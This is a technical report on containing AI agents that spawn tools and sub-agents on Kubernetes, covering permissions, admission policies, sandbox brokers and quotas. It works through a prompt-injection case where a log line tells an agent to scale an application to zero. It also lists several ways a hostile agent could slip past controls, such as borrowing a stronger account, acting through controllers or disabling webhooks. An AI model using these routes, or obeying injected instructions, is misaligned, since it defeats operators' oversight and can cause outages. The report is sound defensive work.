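# Containing AI agents that create tools and sub-agents on Kubernetes

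## How agents on a cluster create processes, tools and other agents

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs software across a group of machines, called a cluster. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through a tool and reads the result. Operators have begun to run agents on Kubernetes, partly because the applications those agents manage already run there (Podala Narasimha, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, 2026).

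Containing an agent means limiting, from outside it, what it can create, how much memory and processor time it can use, which addresses it can reach and which tools it can call. With ordinary software, an operator knows roughly what will run, but an agent can write and run programs, start a server that offers new tools, or create further agents during a task. A control therefore has to cover things that did not exist when the operator configured it, and it must work even if the agent is hostile. Many Kubernetes controls act on objects declared to the cluster, so how well they contain an agent depends largely on which of its creations become such objects.

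### From a stored object to a running process

Software on Kubernetes runs in containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and process numbers. It usually shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. One or more containers that share a network address form a pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes schedules. According to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, pods run on worker machines called nodes, and a set of components called the control plane manages both. Operators split a cluster into namespaces, named divisions to which they attach permissions, quotas and policies.

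To run a program once, an engineer sends the API server a description of a Job, the Kubernetes object for a task that runs and then stops. The API server handles every request to create, change or delete a Kubernetes object. It identifies the requester, checks whether that identity may create Jobs in the requested namespace, applies any further rules about the Job's contents, and writes the Job to etcd, the cluster's database, without starting the program.

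Next, the Job controller finds the new Job. A controller is a program that watches Kubernetes objects and creates others to match them. According to Kubernetes' *Controllers*, the Job controller asks the API server for a pod rather than running a container itself. In the Kubernetes project's account of its components, the scheduler then looks for pods that have no node, or machine, and assigns each to a suitable one. On that machine, a program called the kubelet uses software called a container runtime to make sure that the pod's containers run, and the container's first process starts.

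From here on, the process interacts with the node's kernel. To start a second process, it makes a system call, and no message goes to the API server.

Anyone with sufficient rights can extend Kubernetes by adding a custom resource, which is a new type of object, and a controller that acts on it. For example, the Kubernetes project is developing Agent Sandbox for agents that write and execute code. It adds a type called Sandbox, and its controller creates an isolated environment in a pod for each Sandbox object.

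A pod can also call the API server itself, using an identity called a ServiceAccount. Each namespace has a default ServiceAccount, which a pod receives if its specification names no other. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* says that the default account has almost no permissions, but that Kubernetes automatically places its token inside the pod unless the specification disables this. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, the processes in a pod share this identity. A script that an agent has just written can therefore use the agent's token and act with the agent's rights. If several agents share an account, the API server cannot tell them apart by that account. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes such sharing as common and warns that it lets a compromised agent impersonate every other agent on the account.

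### The agent loop and the agent tree

An agent given a goal reasons over its input text, picks a tool and the arguments to pass, and reads the result. It repeats these steps until it decides that it has met the goal. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that nobody knows beforehand how many turns this will take, what they will cost or what path they will follow. Each result becomes part of the text that the model reads on the next turn, so data from any tool can change which tool the agent calls next.

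A tool is any function the agent can call, from a shell command to a remote service. Many agents discover and call tools on servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server describes its tools in ordinary language, and the model uses these descriptions to decide when and how to call each tool. Discovery happens at run time, so an agent can gain abilities without any change to its container.

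One of those abilities may be to start a sub-agent, an agent that does part of the first one's task. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models this with a set of agents *A* and a set of parent–child links *E*. When an agent *a* that has the right to spawn creates a child *b*, the model adds *b* to *A* and the link (*a*, *b*) to *E*. Every sub-agent has exactly one parent and may create sub-agents of its own, so the links form a tree with the first agent at its root. Containment must also cover processes and tools, so in this report an agent tree means a first agent together with every sub-agent, process and tool descended from it.

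An agent framework may record which agent started which, but Kubernetes has no record of this unless a program writes it onto a Kubernetes object. The framework's own record is not a reliable boundary either. Cai and colleagues report that OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, by default denies sub-agents the tool that starts new sessions but leaves them shell access. A sub-agent with a shell, a copy of an agent program and access to a model could start another agent as an ordinary process, which the framework would not record.

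### Five ways to add something at run time

An agent's most direct way to create a process is to start it in its own container. Agents do this constantly, and a single tool call can start many processes. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks on the same eleven coding tasks and counted calls to execve, the Linux system call that loads a new program. MetaGPT, a framework that assigns roles to several agents, averaged 117.2 execve calls per tool call, while CAMEL, another multi-agent framework, averaged 3.0. The API server received no request for any of these processes, and many ended so quickly that periodic readings of the container's resource counters missed them. Hong had to trace kernel events to detect them.

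An agent with suitable permissions can instead create a pod or a Job through the API server. Agents that repair clusters normally have this kind of access. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 failures on live Kubernetes systems, gives agents an MCP server that runs commands for kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line program, including commands that change the cluster. The API server can check each request against the agent's identity. But when an agent creates a Job, the Job controller requests the pod, so a rule that looks only for pods requested by agents will miss it.

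In many designs, the agent asks a service to create an isolated environment for it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build agents, illustrates the reason outside Kubernetes. The agent under test writes a server and the instructions for packaging it in a container, then asks a service on the host to build and run the result. The agent has no direct access to Docker, the software that runs the containers, because that would give it administrator control of the host and of every other container in the test. The service offers the agent four operations: a health check, submission, deployment and deployment status.

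On Kubernetes, the API server usually records some of what the intermediary does, but often very little. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for agent models, creates a pod as a sandbox and then sends all commands and file operations directly to the pod's network address, to avoid the delay of relaying them through the API server. The API server therefore has a record of the sandbox but not of the work done inside it. If the intermediary keeps a stock of ready-made environments, the pod may have been created before the agent's request.

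The fourth route is to start a tool server or connect to one. The API server receives an object only if the tool server runs in its own pod. A tool server that the agent launches inside its own container is another process there, and a connection to an existing server is only network traffic. The operator of a remote tool server can also change what its tools do after the agent has connected.

Finally, an agent may start work in a shared worker, a pod or container that already serves other agents. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that web-search agents share one tool container across many simultaneous requests, while coding agents get a separate terminal container for each request. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a team that began by running several diagnostic investigations in one pod. When one investigation used more memory than expected, it disrupted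 all the others, so the team moved to one Job per investigation, which added two to five seconds of start-up time to each. Agent Substrate, a system in which many agents share a pool of pods, is attractive partly because sharing avoids this delay.

| What the agent does | Does the API server receive a request? | What it has no record of |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a process in its own container | No | The process and all its descendants |
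| Creates a pod or Job | Yes, under the agent's ServiceAccount | Processes inside the new pod |
| Asks an intermediary for an environment | Usually, under the intermediary's identity | The agent behind the request, unless the intermediary records it; commands sent directly to the pod |
| Starts or connects to a tool server | Only if the server gets a new pod | Local servers, connections, changed tools |
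| Joins other agents in a shared worker | For the worker's pod, but not normally for each agent | Which agents the worker is serving |

The "No" in the table's top row is the most important entry because an agent that can run a shell can launch a local tool server, a second agent or a program it has just written. This gives it much of what the other routes offer without creating any Kubernetes objects. Rules about who may create pods and quotas on how many don't prevent this. Other controls, such as control groups (the Linux kernel's means of limiting a set of processes), apply to a whole container or pod and cover all its processes, whether or not anyone declared them.

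### KubeIntellect, an early system that writes its own tools

KubeIntellect (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) is an assistant that manages a Kubernetes cluster from requests in plain language. A supervising model passes each request to an agent that specialises in one area, such as logs, metrics or permissions. If no existing tool fits, a code-generating agent writes a Python function, runs it, and checks that the output has the right form and that it answers the request. The agent then gives the function a name and description and adds it to a file of tools, which other agents can use immediately and in later tasks.

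Of 200 test requests, 77 matched no existing tool. The system created and registered new tools for 63 of these and failed on the other 14 after three retries each, a success rate of 82%. The paper reports 93% for tool creation, which matches the share of all 200 requests that did not end in one of those failures (186). Writing the code took 8.4 seconds on average, and registering a tool took about 0.01 seconds. The experiment dates from September 2025 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so its failure rate doesn't indicate what current models can do.

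The way the system registered tools is still relevant. It added lines to a file, which involves no new pod and need not involve a new process. The API server would receive requests only when a tool read or changed the cluster, and would have no way to detect that a model had written the tool's code. The system asked people for clarification or approval after 118 agent responses, some of them during tool creation. But the test stage, which the paper calls a sandbox, ran new code in a Python interpreter inside the system's own process. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini acknowledge that this risks arbitrary code execution, data leaks, resource exhaustion and persistent malicious code.

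### Dependencies, destinations and resource use

Agents don't fit the assumptions that Kubernetes operators normally make when they write permissions, network rules and resource limits. Operators usually know how a program behaves, and assume that it depends on a fixed set of components, calls a fixed list of services and uses a fairly steady amount of memory. The diagnostic agent that InfoQ describes may query one log service and stop, or may go on to network telemetry, performance metrics and security events, depending on what it finds. A simple investigation takes about 200 megabytes of memory and 90 seconds, while one that spans four domains can take 4 gigabytes and 15 minutes.

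Even within a single task, an agent uses almost no processor time while it waits for a model's reply, then a great deal when it runs a tool. *TenonAgent* (2026) adds that each step can alter the files, installed dependencies and running processes that the next step starts from, while Kubernetes applies static limits per container or pod. Steinder and Franke observe that when a model decides which sub-agents to spawn, the pattern of communication between agents emerges only as the system runs, whereas operators declare roles and network labels at deployment.

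Operators can set fixed resource limits for such agents, but they cannot fit them closely to an agent's needs, so the limits will be too loose for most tasks and too tight for a few. InfoQ's article overstates the problem when it concludes that it is impossible to establish static resource limits or a network policy that anticipates whatever the agents will need. The article's own Job template caps every investigation at two processor cores, 4 gibibytes of memory and 900 seconds, and its sample configuration for a read-only agent allows outgoing traffic only to data sources.

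In Hong's measurements, the choice of framework explained 53% of the variation in peak memory and the choice of task only 4%, though all the tasks were coding tasks. An operator who knows the framework can therefore partly predict an honest agent's peak memory, but a hostile agent can write and run a program that behaves unlike any framework.

### What to assume about the agent

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper does not treat the model as a security boundary. Its main concern is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads change what it does. On a cluster, that material might be a log line from a program the attacker controls, an incident ticket or a tool description. The attacker may also run or take over a tool server, influence the code the agent writes, or be a user with limited permissions who tries to get the agent to do things those permissions don't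 allow. The paper assumes that once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses all the agent's later tool calls and their arguments. Neither instructions in the agent's prompt nor a spawning limit that the agent's own process enforces would then offer any protection.

The same threat model covers harm caused by model error or a feedback loop, without an attacker. In one of the paper's examples, an agent keeps restarting an application when the fault is in a downstream database, and the restarts make the outage worse. Podala Narasimha considers such runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary. Showing that a limit works against them also takes different evidence, because a limit that a determined attacker could evade may still stop an agent that is stuck in a loop.

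The paper treats the Kubernetes control plane, the policy engines, the identity provider and the gateway that checks tool calls as trusted. It trusts the kernel and container runtime on each node only as far as the chosen form of isolation justifies. The model, the agent process, everything it reads and all the code it generates are untrusted. One of the paper's principles is that every agent action should go through the gateway or the API server, but starting a process inside a container goes through neither. For generated code, the paper relies on separate sandboxes, restricted networking and monitoring in the kernel.

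The paper proposes a framework but does not test it. Podala Narasimha matches ten classes of threat to layers of control and reasons through four attacks, but reports no attack success rates or figures for added delay or cost. The paper only proposes the experiments that would measure these, including one that switches off the upper layers to test whether a lower layer works on its own.

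## Permissions and admission rules for new objects

An agent can add a pod to a cluster only through a request to the API server, sent either by the agent itself or by another program on its behalf. The API server separately checks who is making the request and what the new object contains, and it can refuse the request on either basis. An operator who wants to contain agents needs both checks.

### The path of a creation request

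Suppose an agent runs in the `agents` namespace under a ServiceAccount called `repair`, and asks to create a Job in the `shop` namespace. According to the Kubernetes documentation on API access, the API server first authenticates the request. It reads the agent's token and works out a username, here `system:serviceaccount:agents:repair`. If the token is invalid, the server rejects the request with an error.

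The API server then checks authorisation by looking for a rule that lets this username create Jobs in `shop`. On most clusters these are RBAC rules. A Role lists the permitted operations on each type of object, and a RoleBinding gives the Role to an identity. RBAC rules can only add permissions, so an operator restricts an agent by leaving permissions out of its rules. At this stage the API server checks the requester, the operation, the type of object and the namespace, but not the object's contents.

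Admission control has access to the whole object. Mutating admission runs first and may change the object, for example by filling in a missing value. Validating admission then accepts or rejects the result. A single rejection at this stage blocks the request, whereas authorisation requires approval from only one of the cluster's authorisation systems. If the object is accepted, the API server checks that it is valid for its type and writes it to etcd.

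Admission control covers requests to create, change or delete objects, and requests to connect to them, such as opening a shell in a running container. It does not cover reads, so only the permission rules can stop an agent from reading Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* points out that permission to list or watch Secrets reveals their contents, just as permission to get them does.

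### Why permission to create pods is so broad

An agent whose only permission is to create pods in one namespace can still run a pod under any ServiceAccount in that namespace, because RBAC does not check whether the requester has a right to the account named in the pod's specification. The specification can also mount any Secret in the namespace as a file.

Suppose the `shop` namespace contains a service account, `deployer`, that can change every Deployment there. It also contains a Secret with a database password. The `repair` agent has no permission to read Secrets or change Deployments, but it creates a pod that runs as `deployer`, mounts the Secret and starts a script the agent has just written. The script can now read the password and call the API server with `deployer`'s permissions. RBAC has worked as designed at every step, but the agent tree now includes a child with more permissions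 than its parent.

RBAC's safeguard against this kind of growth applies only to Roles and bindings. An identity generally cannot create a Role with more rights than it has itself unless it holds the `escalate` permission, and it cannot create a binding to a Role whose rights it lacks unless it holds the `bind` permission. Creating a pod that uses an existing account involves no new Role or binding, so the safeguard does not apply. Kubernetes advises operators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak and to use separate namespaces for things that need different levels of trust. If an agent must create pods, the namespace where it does so should contain only accounts and Secrets that the agent is allowed to have.

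Podala Narasimha recommends giving each agent its own ServiceAccount, with permissions limited to particular namespaces and read-only by default. Those permissions should exclude running commands in existing pods, reading Secrets, issuing ServiceAccount tokens and editing RBAC objects, because an agent could use any of these to gain more rights directly.

Permission to get `nodes/proxy` sounds read-only, but it lets its holder run commands in every pod on a node through the kubelet, bypassing admission control and the audit log. Operators used to grant it to monitoring programs. Techzine's *Kubernetes v1.36 enhances security and AI support* reports that finer permissions for the kubelet became generally available in that release, so an agent that only monitors a cluster no longer needs `nodes/proxy`. Wildcard permissions are also dangerous because they cover types of object that do not exist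 yet. If an operator later installs an extension whose controller creates pods, an agent with a wildcard can immediately use that extension to create them.

CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project, recommends giving every agent instance a unique identity, with credentials that expire when the agent stops and permissions limited to the task at hand. To apply this to sub-agents, a program has to create a ServiceAccount and a binding each time an agent spawns another. The parent agent should not be that program. RBAC normally prevents an agent from granting rights it doesn't have, but a hostile parent could still give its own rights to other identities, and those identities would keep the rights after the parent was gone.

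### Asking a broker for a fixed template

An administrator can instead deny the agent permission to create pods and have it request environments from a broker, which is a service or controller that creates them from templates. The administrator writes the templates, which fix the image, ServiceAccount, volumes and isolation. The agent chooses a template and may supply a few values.

The documentation for Ray, a system for running Python programs across many machines, gives a working example based on Agent Sandbox. The example's Role allows Ray's workers to create and delete SandboxClaims, which are requests for a sandbox made from a template. The workers can read Sandbox objects but not create them, and they have no permissions on pods. Because a Sandbox object contains a full pod specification, an agent that could write one could effectively create pods.

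Templates also let the administrator change the isolation later. In Red Hat's version of Agent Sandbox, changing one field in the template moves new sandboxes to hardware-level isolation, and developers keep using the same API (Red Hat, 2026). An agent that could create pods directly would choose its own isolation. Templates are less flexible than direct pod creation, however, because an agent that unexpectedly needs a graphics processor has to wait until somebody writes a template that includes one.

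Ray's example gives the broker's Role to the default ServiceAccount in the default namespace. Any other pod there without a specified account can therefore create sandboxes too, unless its token is turned off. An optional feature that suspends idle sandboxes also needs permission to patch Sandbox objects. The feature changes only the operating mode, but RBAC cannot limit a patch to one field, so anyone with the permission can try to rewrite the pod specification before the controller recreates the pod. An admission rule would prevent this by comparing the old and new objects and accepting changes only to the operating mode.

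The broker can also be a separate program that holds the permissions itself. One Agent Sandbox example uses a dispatcher that collects jobs from Anthropic's work queue and creates one claim per job. In Podala Narasimha's design, a tool server requests the sandboxes, and the agent has no network route to the API server.

The broker then becomes a target, because an agent that can get it to pass along an arbitrary pod specification regains the permission the operator took away. A sound broker accepts only a template name and a short list of values, and records on the new object which agent requested it. When agents create claims directly, RBAC controls who may create a claim but not which template the claim names, so an operator with a more permissive template in the same namespace needs an admission rule to stop agents from using it.

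### Built-in policies, webhooks and policy engines

RBAC can let an agent scale a Deployment, the Kubernetes object that keeps a chosen number of identical pods running. But RBAC cannot forbid scaling the Deployment to zero, because that depends on a number inside the request. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, stable since v1.30, can enforce this limit. An administrator writes a rule in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for logical expressions, and the API server evaluates it without calling another service. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives the example `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, which limits a Deployment to five pods.

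A policy has no effect until the administrator creates a binding, which selects where it applies. The binding also sets whether the API server rejects a request that violates the policy, returns a warning or only records the violation in the audit log. If an expression in the policy produces an error, the API server by default treats it as a failure and takes the action set in the binding.

The limit can come from a separate parameter object, so that it can be, say, three pods in test namespaces and 100 elsewhere. The operator must then protect that object too, because an agent with permission to edit it can raise its own limit. Some bindings accept any request when the parameter object is missing, and under those bindings deleting the object removes the limit.

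MutatingAdmissionPolicy uses the same language to change objects and has been stable since v1.36. The current release, v1.37, came out in August 2026, and the Kubernetes project plans to release v1.38 on 16 December.

The older way to add custom rules is an admission webhook. The API server sends the object to a separate program over the network and waits for it to allow or reject the object. Kyverno and Gatekeeper, two widely used open-source policy engines, were built around webhooks and offer libraries of ready-made rules. Unlike a CEL expression, a webhook can look up information from other sources. Kubernetes introduced built-in policies partly because webhooks are a burden to develop and run (Kubernetes, 2022).

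An operator has to decide in advance what happens if the webhook does not respond. If its failure setting is `Fail`, the API server rejects every request that the webhook should have checked. Chainguard's *Are Kubernetes Validating Admission Policies the end of admission controllers?* describes how one broken webhook can block all deployments. If the webhook's rules cover its own pods, it may even block its own replacement. If the setting is `Ignore`, the API server lets the requests through unchecked.

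`Ignore` is a poor choice against a hostile agent, which could overload or stop the webhook and then create objects the webhook would have rejected. `Fail` lets the same agent halt deployments, but on most clusters that outage is easier to recover from than an uncontrolled pod. Rules that must always hold belong in built-in policies where CEL can express them, and webhooks are best kept for checks that need outside information.

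Policies and webhook configurations are Kubernetes objects, so anyone with permission to delete them can disable them. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy cannot prevent this, because Kubernetes exempts admission objects from such policies. A feature now in beta, described in the v1.37 announcement (Kubernetes, 2026), addresses this by loading policies from files on the API server's disk. These policies take effect as soon as the API server starts, work while etcd is down, and can block changes to the ordinary admission objects. Customers of managed Kubernetes services usually have no access to that disk, so they depend on the provider to offer the feature. In any case, no agent should have write access to admission objects.

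### Signed images for tool servers

When a tool server runs in its own pod, admission control can check its image, the package of files the container starts from. Podala Narasimha would admit a tool server only if its image comes from an internal registry and a trusted publisher has signed it. The paper also refers to images by digest, a hash of their contents, so that nobody can substitute a different program under the same name.

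A CEL expression can check the name of an image's registry and require a digest, but it cannot fetch and verify a signature. Operators therefore use a policy engine such as Kyverno with signing tools such as Sigstore's cosign. Among the large cloud services, Google offers Binary Authorization, Microsoft customers can use a verifier called Ratify, and Amazon customers can sign images with AWS Signer and verify the signatures at admission.

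A valid signature shows who published the image and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show what the container will do. A signed Python image runs whatever script the pod specification gives it, and the sample of an acceptable sandbox in Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* passes its Python code this way. For a tool server, the operator should also fix the command and its arguments, and restrict the volumes from which the server could load other code.

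Signature checks cannot verify tools that arrive without a new image, such as those that run on remote servers or as local processes, or tools that KubeIntellect adds to a file. They also miss changes that a server makes to its tool descriptions after it has started. Podala Narasimha relies on checks at the gateway to catch these changes.

### A policy that matches the agent's identity

Podala Narasimha gives a sample ValidatingAdmissionPolicy to stop agents from deleting workloads or scaling them to zero. It covers requests to create, update, delete or scale Deployments and StatefulSets, which are similar to Deployments but give each pod a lasting name and storage. The policy applies only to requests from ServiceAccounts in the `agents` namespace, whose usernames begin with `system:serviceaccount:agents:`.

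The API server then tests three conditions. The target namespace must not be `agents` or start with `kube-`, the prefix of the namespaces that hold Kubernetes' own components. The operation must not be a deletion. If the object specifies a number of pods, that number must be greater than zero.

In one of the paper's attacks, a malicious log line contains an instruction for an agent to free capacity by scaling an application called `checkout` to zero. Suppose the agent obeys and RBAC lets it update Deployments. It submits the `checkout` Deployment with its pod count set to zero. The username matches, the namespace is acceptable and the operation is an update, but the last condition fails, so the API server rejects the request and records the violation in the audit log. The agent cannot avoid this check by bypassing the gateway and calling the API server directly with its own token.

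The policy may not block a `kubectl scale` command that sets the number of pods to zero. The command changes a small Scale object instead of the whole Deployment, and Kubernetes omits the number of pods from that object's data when the number is zero. Since the policy accepts objects that give no number, it would probably allow this request. The paper reports no test of the policy, so an operator should try the command before relying on the policy.

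The policy's list of types leaves out pods, Jobs, and DaemonSets (which run one pod on each node). If RBAC allows it, an agent could keep deleting an application's pods as fast as Kubernetes replaces them, or start any number of Jobs. It could also disable a Deployment without changing its configured number of pods, by choosing the update strategy that stops all the old pods first and naming an image that does not exist. The old pods would stop and the new ones would fail to start.

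The username check is a bigger problem because it does not fit the architecture that the same paper proposes. In that architecture, the agent has no route to the API server. It calls a tool server in another namespace, which changes the cluster under its own ServiceAccount. That account's username does not start with `system:serviceaccount:agents:`, so the policy as printed would not apply. Yet in its account of the log-line attack, the paper relies on this policy to stop the request if the gateway fails. Podala Narasimha writes elsewhere that such policies should match tool identities as well as agent identities. Adding them is a small change, but anyone who copies the sample unchanged will have a policy that does not cover the tool server.

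Impersonation also bypasses the policy. The paper suggests that an agent acting for a user may call the API server in that user's name, so that it cannot exceed the user's permissions. Admission control then receives the user's name, and the policy skips the request. The policy's namespace condition does not cover `agentgateway-system`, where the paper's gateway runs, so only RBAC keeps an agent from modifying the gateway that is meant to control it.

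### When a controller makes the request

A rule that depends on the requester's identity can also miss what an agent does through a controller. For example, a policy might require every pod that an agent creates to run as a weak ServiceAccount called `runner`. The agent could instead create a Job and specify the `deployer` ServiceAccount in its pod template, the part that describes the pods to create. The policy checks only pods, so it doesn't apply to the Job. The Job controller then requests the pod, normally under its own account in `kube-system`. The policy doesn't apply to that request either, because it doesn't come from an agent, so the pod starts with `deployer`'s rights.

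An agent can also delete Deployments indirectly. If it has permission to delete a namespace, it can send one request to do so, and a controller then removes the Deployments inside. Podala Narasimha's policy would not apply to either step.

Scaling a workload to zero through a controller has become easier since v1.37. A HorizontalPodAutoscaler is an object that sets how a controller adjusts the number of pods to match demand. According to Kubernetes, autoscalers are now allowed by default to reduce a workload to zero pods, provided that they measure demand by something other than the pods' own processor or memory use, such as the length of a queue. An agent with permission to edit autoscalers could set the minimum to zero and choose a measure that is always zero. The controller would then scale the workload to zero under its own identity.

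One remedy is to check the pod template when an agent creates the object that contains it, because that request still carries the agent's identity. However, the operator needs a rule for every type of object that an agent may create, including custom resources, which may store the template in a different place.

The operator can also apply the rule to pods, for every requester in a namespace. This covers pods created by any controller, including controllers added later, but the pod request doesn't show which agent was behind it. A mutating policy can preserve that link by copying the agent's username into an annotation in the Job's pod template, which the Job controller then copies to the pod. A validating policy has to stop agents from forging or changing the annotation. All of this is easier if RBAC limits agents to one or two types of object.

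### A policy that matches the object's contents

The example policy that Agent Sandbox publishes applies to every Sandbox object and checks the pod specification inside it, regardless of who made the request.

A sandbox's specification must select gVisor, a runtime that puts an additional kernel between the container and the host. It must turn off the automatic ServiceAccount token, and it must not add a token or certificate through a projected volume, which combines data from several sources. The ban on certificates has become more relevant since Kubernetes v1.37, when the built-in mechanism for issuing certificates to pods became stable. A sandbox may not use the host's network, process list, ports or files. It must run as an ordinary user without any Linux capabilities, which are individual administrator rights. Every container must have a processor limit and a memory limit. Two of the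 remaining rules direct the pod to gVisor machines on Google's service.

A pod can have init containers, which run before its main containers to prepare the environment, and ephemeral containers, which engineers add to a running pod for debugging. The policy merges all three types into one list and applies the container rules to each container. The documentation gives the example of a pod with a harmless main container and an init container called `evil-setup`, configured to run in privileged mode, which would give it almost unrestricted access to the host. A rule that checked only the main containers would accept this pod.

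The project's automated tests submitted one acceptable Sandbox and 17 faulty ones to a real API server, which accepted the first and rejected the rest. The tests need no full cluster and start no containers, so they check the rules but not how well gVisor isolates code.

The policy applies no matter who makes the request, so it also covers objects that controllers create. When a user submits a claim, the Agent Sandbox controller tries to create the Sandbox, and the API server rejects the Sandbox if it violates the policy. The claim remains in the cluster and the error appears in the controller's log, which the agent may be unable to read. Without an explanation, the agent might keep submitting claims. Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* describes a similar policy that also covers templates, so an administrator learns of a faulty template when submitting it.

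The project's rules don't cover images or ordinary Secret volumes. An agent that is allowed to create Sandboxes directly could therefore mount a Secret from the same namespace, despite the ban on tokens. Operators can prevent this by keeping Secrets out of the namespace or by allowing agents to create only claims.

### Raw pods and the Pod Security Standards

All these rules apply only to Sandbox objects. If an agent may also create pods or Jobs, it can submit the same container as a plain pod, with the ordinary runtime, a ServiceAccount token and the host's files mounted, and the API server will not evaluate the policy. Ephemeral containers pose a similar but smaller problem, because Kubernetes adds them through a request on the running pod, so a check on the Sandbox object cannot block them.

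The Pod Security Standards are three sets of rules for pods: Privileged, Baseline and Restricted, from the loosest to the strictest. An operator selects one by labelling a namespace, and an admission check built into Kubernetes, stable since v1.25, enforces it. The check applies to pods no matter who or what requests them, including controllers, and to ephemeral containers added later. If an agent creates a Job whose pod template violates the standard, the API server stores the Job but rejects its pods. Podala Narasimha enforces the Restricted standard in the namespaces for agents, tools and sandboxes.

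| | Agent Sandbox example policy | Restricted standard |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Sandbox objects | Every pod in the labelled namespace |
| gVisor runtime | Required | No rule |
| Automatic ServiceAccount token | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Host network, processes and files; privileged mode | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ordinary user without capabilities | Required | Required, but a container may keep one minor capability |
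| Processor and memory limits | Required | No rule |
| Filter on system calls | No listed rule | Required |
| Ordinary Secret volumes | No listed rule | Allowed |

The Restricted standard blocks the most direct ways for a pod to take over its node, but it still lets an agent create a pod that shares the host's kernel, runs as a powerful ServiceAccount and has no memory limit. An operator who allows agents to create pods needs an additional pod policy that covers the runtime, ServiceAccount, token and resource limits. Most agents that only need somewhere to run code can use a broker instead, so the operator has no reason to let them create pods.

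The namespace's label needs protection as well. Kubernetes warns that anyone who may patch a Namespace object can change its labels to select a looser standard. Changing labels can also open network access, because network policies often use them to choose which namespaces may connect.

### Counting agents and following processes

Admission policies evaluate each request separately. A CEL expression can use the new object, the previous version, the details of the request, the parameters, the namespace and the requester's permissions, but it cannot look up the other objects in the cluster. The rule that limits a Deployment to five pods would therefore let an agent create 20 Deployments with five pods each.

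An admission policy expression also cannot determine a new pod's depth in an agent tree unless a trusted program has recorded it on the object. If agents could set this value themselves, a hostile agent would label each of its descendants as the first agent in the tree. A webhook can look up and count existing objects, but two simultaneous requests may both pass the check and together exceed the limit. Kubernetes has a separate mechanism, ResourceQuota, that limits the total objects and resources in a namespace, but it does not track parent-child relationships either.

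Processes in a running pod can start other processes without a request to the API server. Admission control can reject an attempt to open a shell through the API server, but it does not receive the commands run in that shell. It can still set the pod's conditions before the first process starts. If a policy requires a memory limit and gVisor and keeps the ServiceAccount token out of the pod, those conditions apply to every later process in the pod, including undeclared tools and sub-agents.

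## Quotas on a growing tree of agents

When a namespace has a ResourceQuota, the API server tracks the namespace's total usage and checks new objects against the quota. But operators usually want to limit an agent tree, which may not correspond to exactly one namespace.

### How ResourceQuota and LimitRange work

Each container in a pod can declare a request, the processor time or memory that the scheduler reserves for it, and a limit, the most it may use. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, a quota can cap the sum of the requests, the sum of the limits, or both, across all unfinished pods in a namespace. If a new pod would exceed the cap, the API server rejects it with error 403. Suppose the `agents` namespace has a quota of 20 processors and 40 GiB of memory, and each agent's pod declares half a processor and 1 GiB. The API server accepts 40 pods and rejects any more until one finishes.

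The API server records the new total on the ResourceQuota object before it accepts a pod, and retries if another request has changed the object in the meantime. This prevents two simultaneous requests from both taking the last place in the quota, which could happen with a webhook that only counts pods.

An operator should cap limits as well as requests. Otherwise, an agent that writes its own pod specifications can request almost nothing, set a very high limit and use far more than the amount counted against the quota. A quota on processor time or memory forces every new pod to declare a figure for that resource, but a quota on temporary disk space does not. Pods that declare no figure for disk space don't count toward that quota, so an agent can avoid the cap by leaving the field out.

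A LimitRange closes this gap by adding default requests and limits to containers that lack them. It can also set a minimum and maximum size, so one agent cannot take the whole quota. The defaults sometimes conflict with a pod's own figures. In an example from Kubernetes' *Policies*, a pod requests 0.7 of a processor and sets no limit, the LimitRange adds a limit of 0.5, and the API server rejects the pod because its request exceeds its limit. If a namespace has two LimitRanges with different defaults, Kubernetes does not guarantee which default it will apply.

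Quotas can also count objects, including custom resources. For Agent Sandbox, the quota entries are `count/sandboxes.agents.x-k8s.io` and `count/sandboxclaims.extensions.agents.x-k8s.io`. With a cap on claims, the API server rejects the agent's own request once the cap is reached. If only Sandboxes are capped, a claim can be accepted and then left waiting, as happens when an admission check fails. Sandboxes that a pool has started in advance also count towards the Sandbox quota, even when no agent is using them.

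Changing a quota has no effect on existing objects. If an operator sets it to zero when agents are multiplying out of control, no new pods can start, but the existing agents keep running. The agents must not have permission to edit or delete the quota, which the Kubernetes documentation suggests protecting with a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. A sub-agent that starts as a process in an existing pod doesn't count toward the quota, so only that pod's limits restrict it.

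### The size of a tree

Suppose every agent starts *b* sub-agents, down to *d* levels below the first agent. There is one agent at the top, then *b*, then *b*², and so on, which gives a total of

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

Multiplying by *b* gives

bN = b + b² + … + b^(d+1).

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except two terms, so (b − 1)N = b^(d+1) − 1. For *b* greater than 1,

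N = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

With *b* = 3 and *d* = 3, the total is (81 − 1)/2 = 40 agents: the first agent, 3 children, 9 grandchildren and 27 leaves (agents with no sub-agents). If they all run at once, with half a processor and 1 GiB of memory each, they need 20 processors and 40 GiB.

| Sub-agents per parent | Levels below the first agent | Agents | Parents among them | Processors | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
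| 2 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 7.5 | 15 GiB |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 4 | 6.5 | 13 GiB |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 13 | 20 | 40 GiB |
| 3 | 4 | 121 | 40 | 60.5 | 121 GiB |
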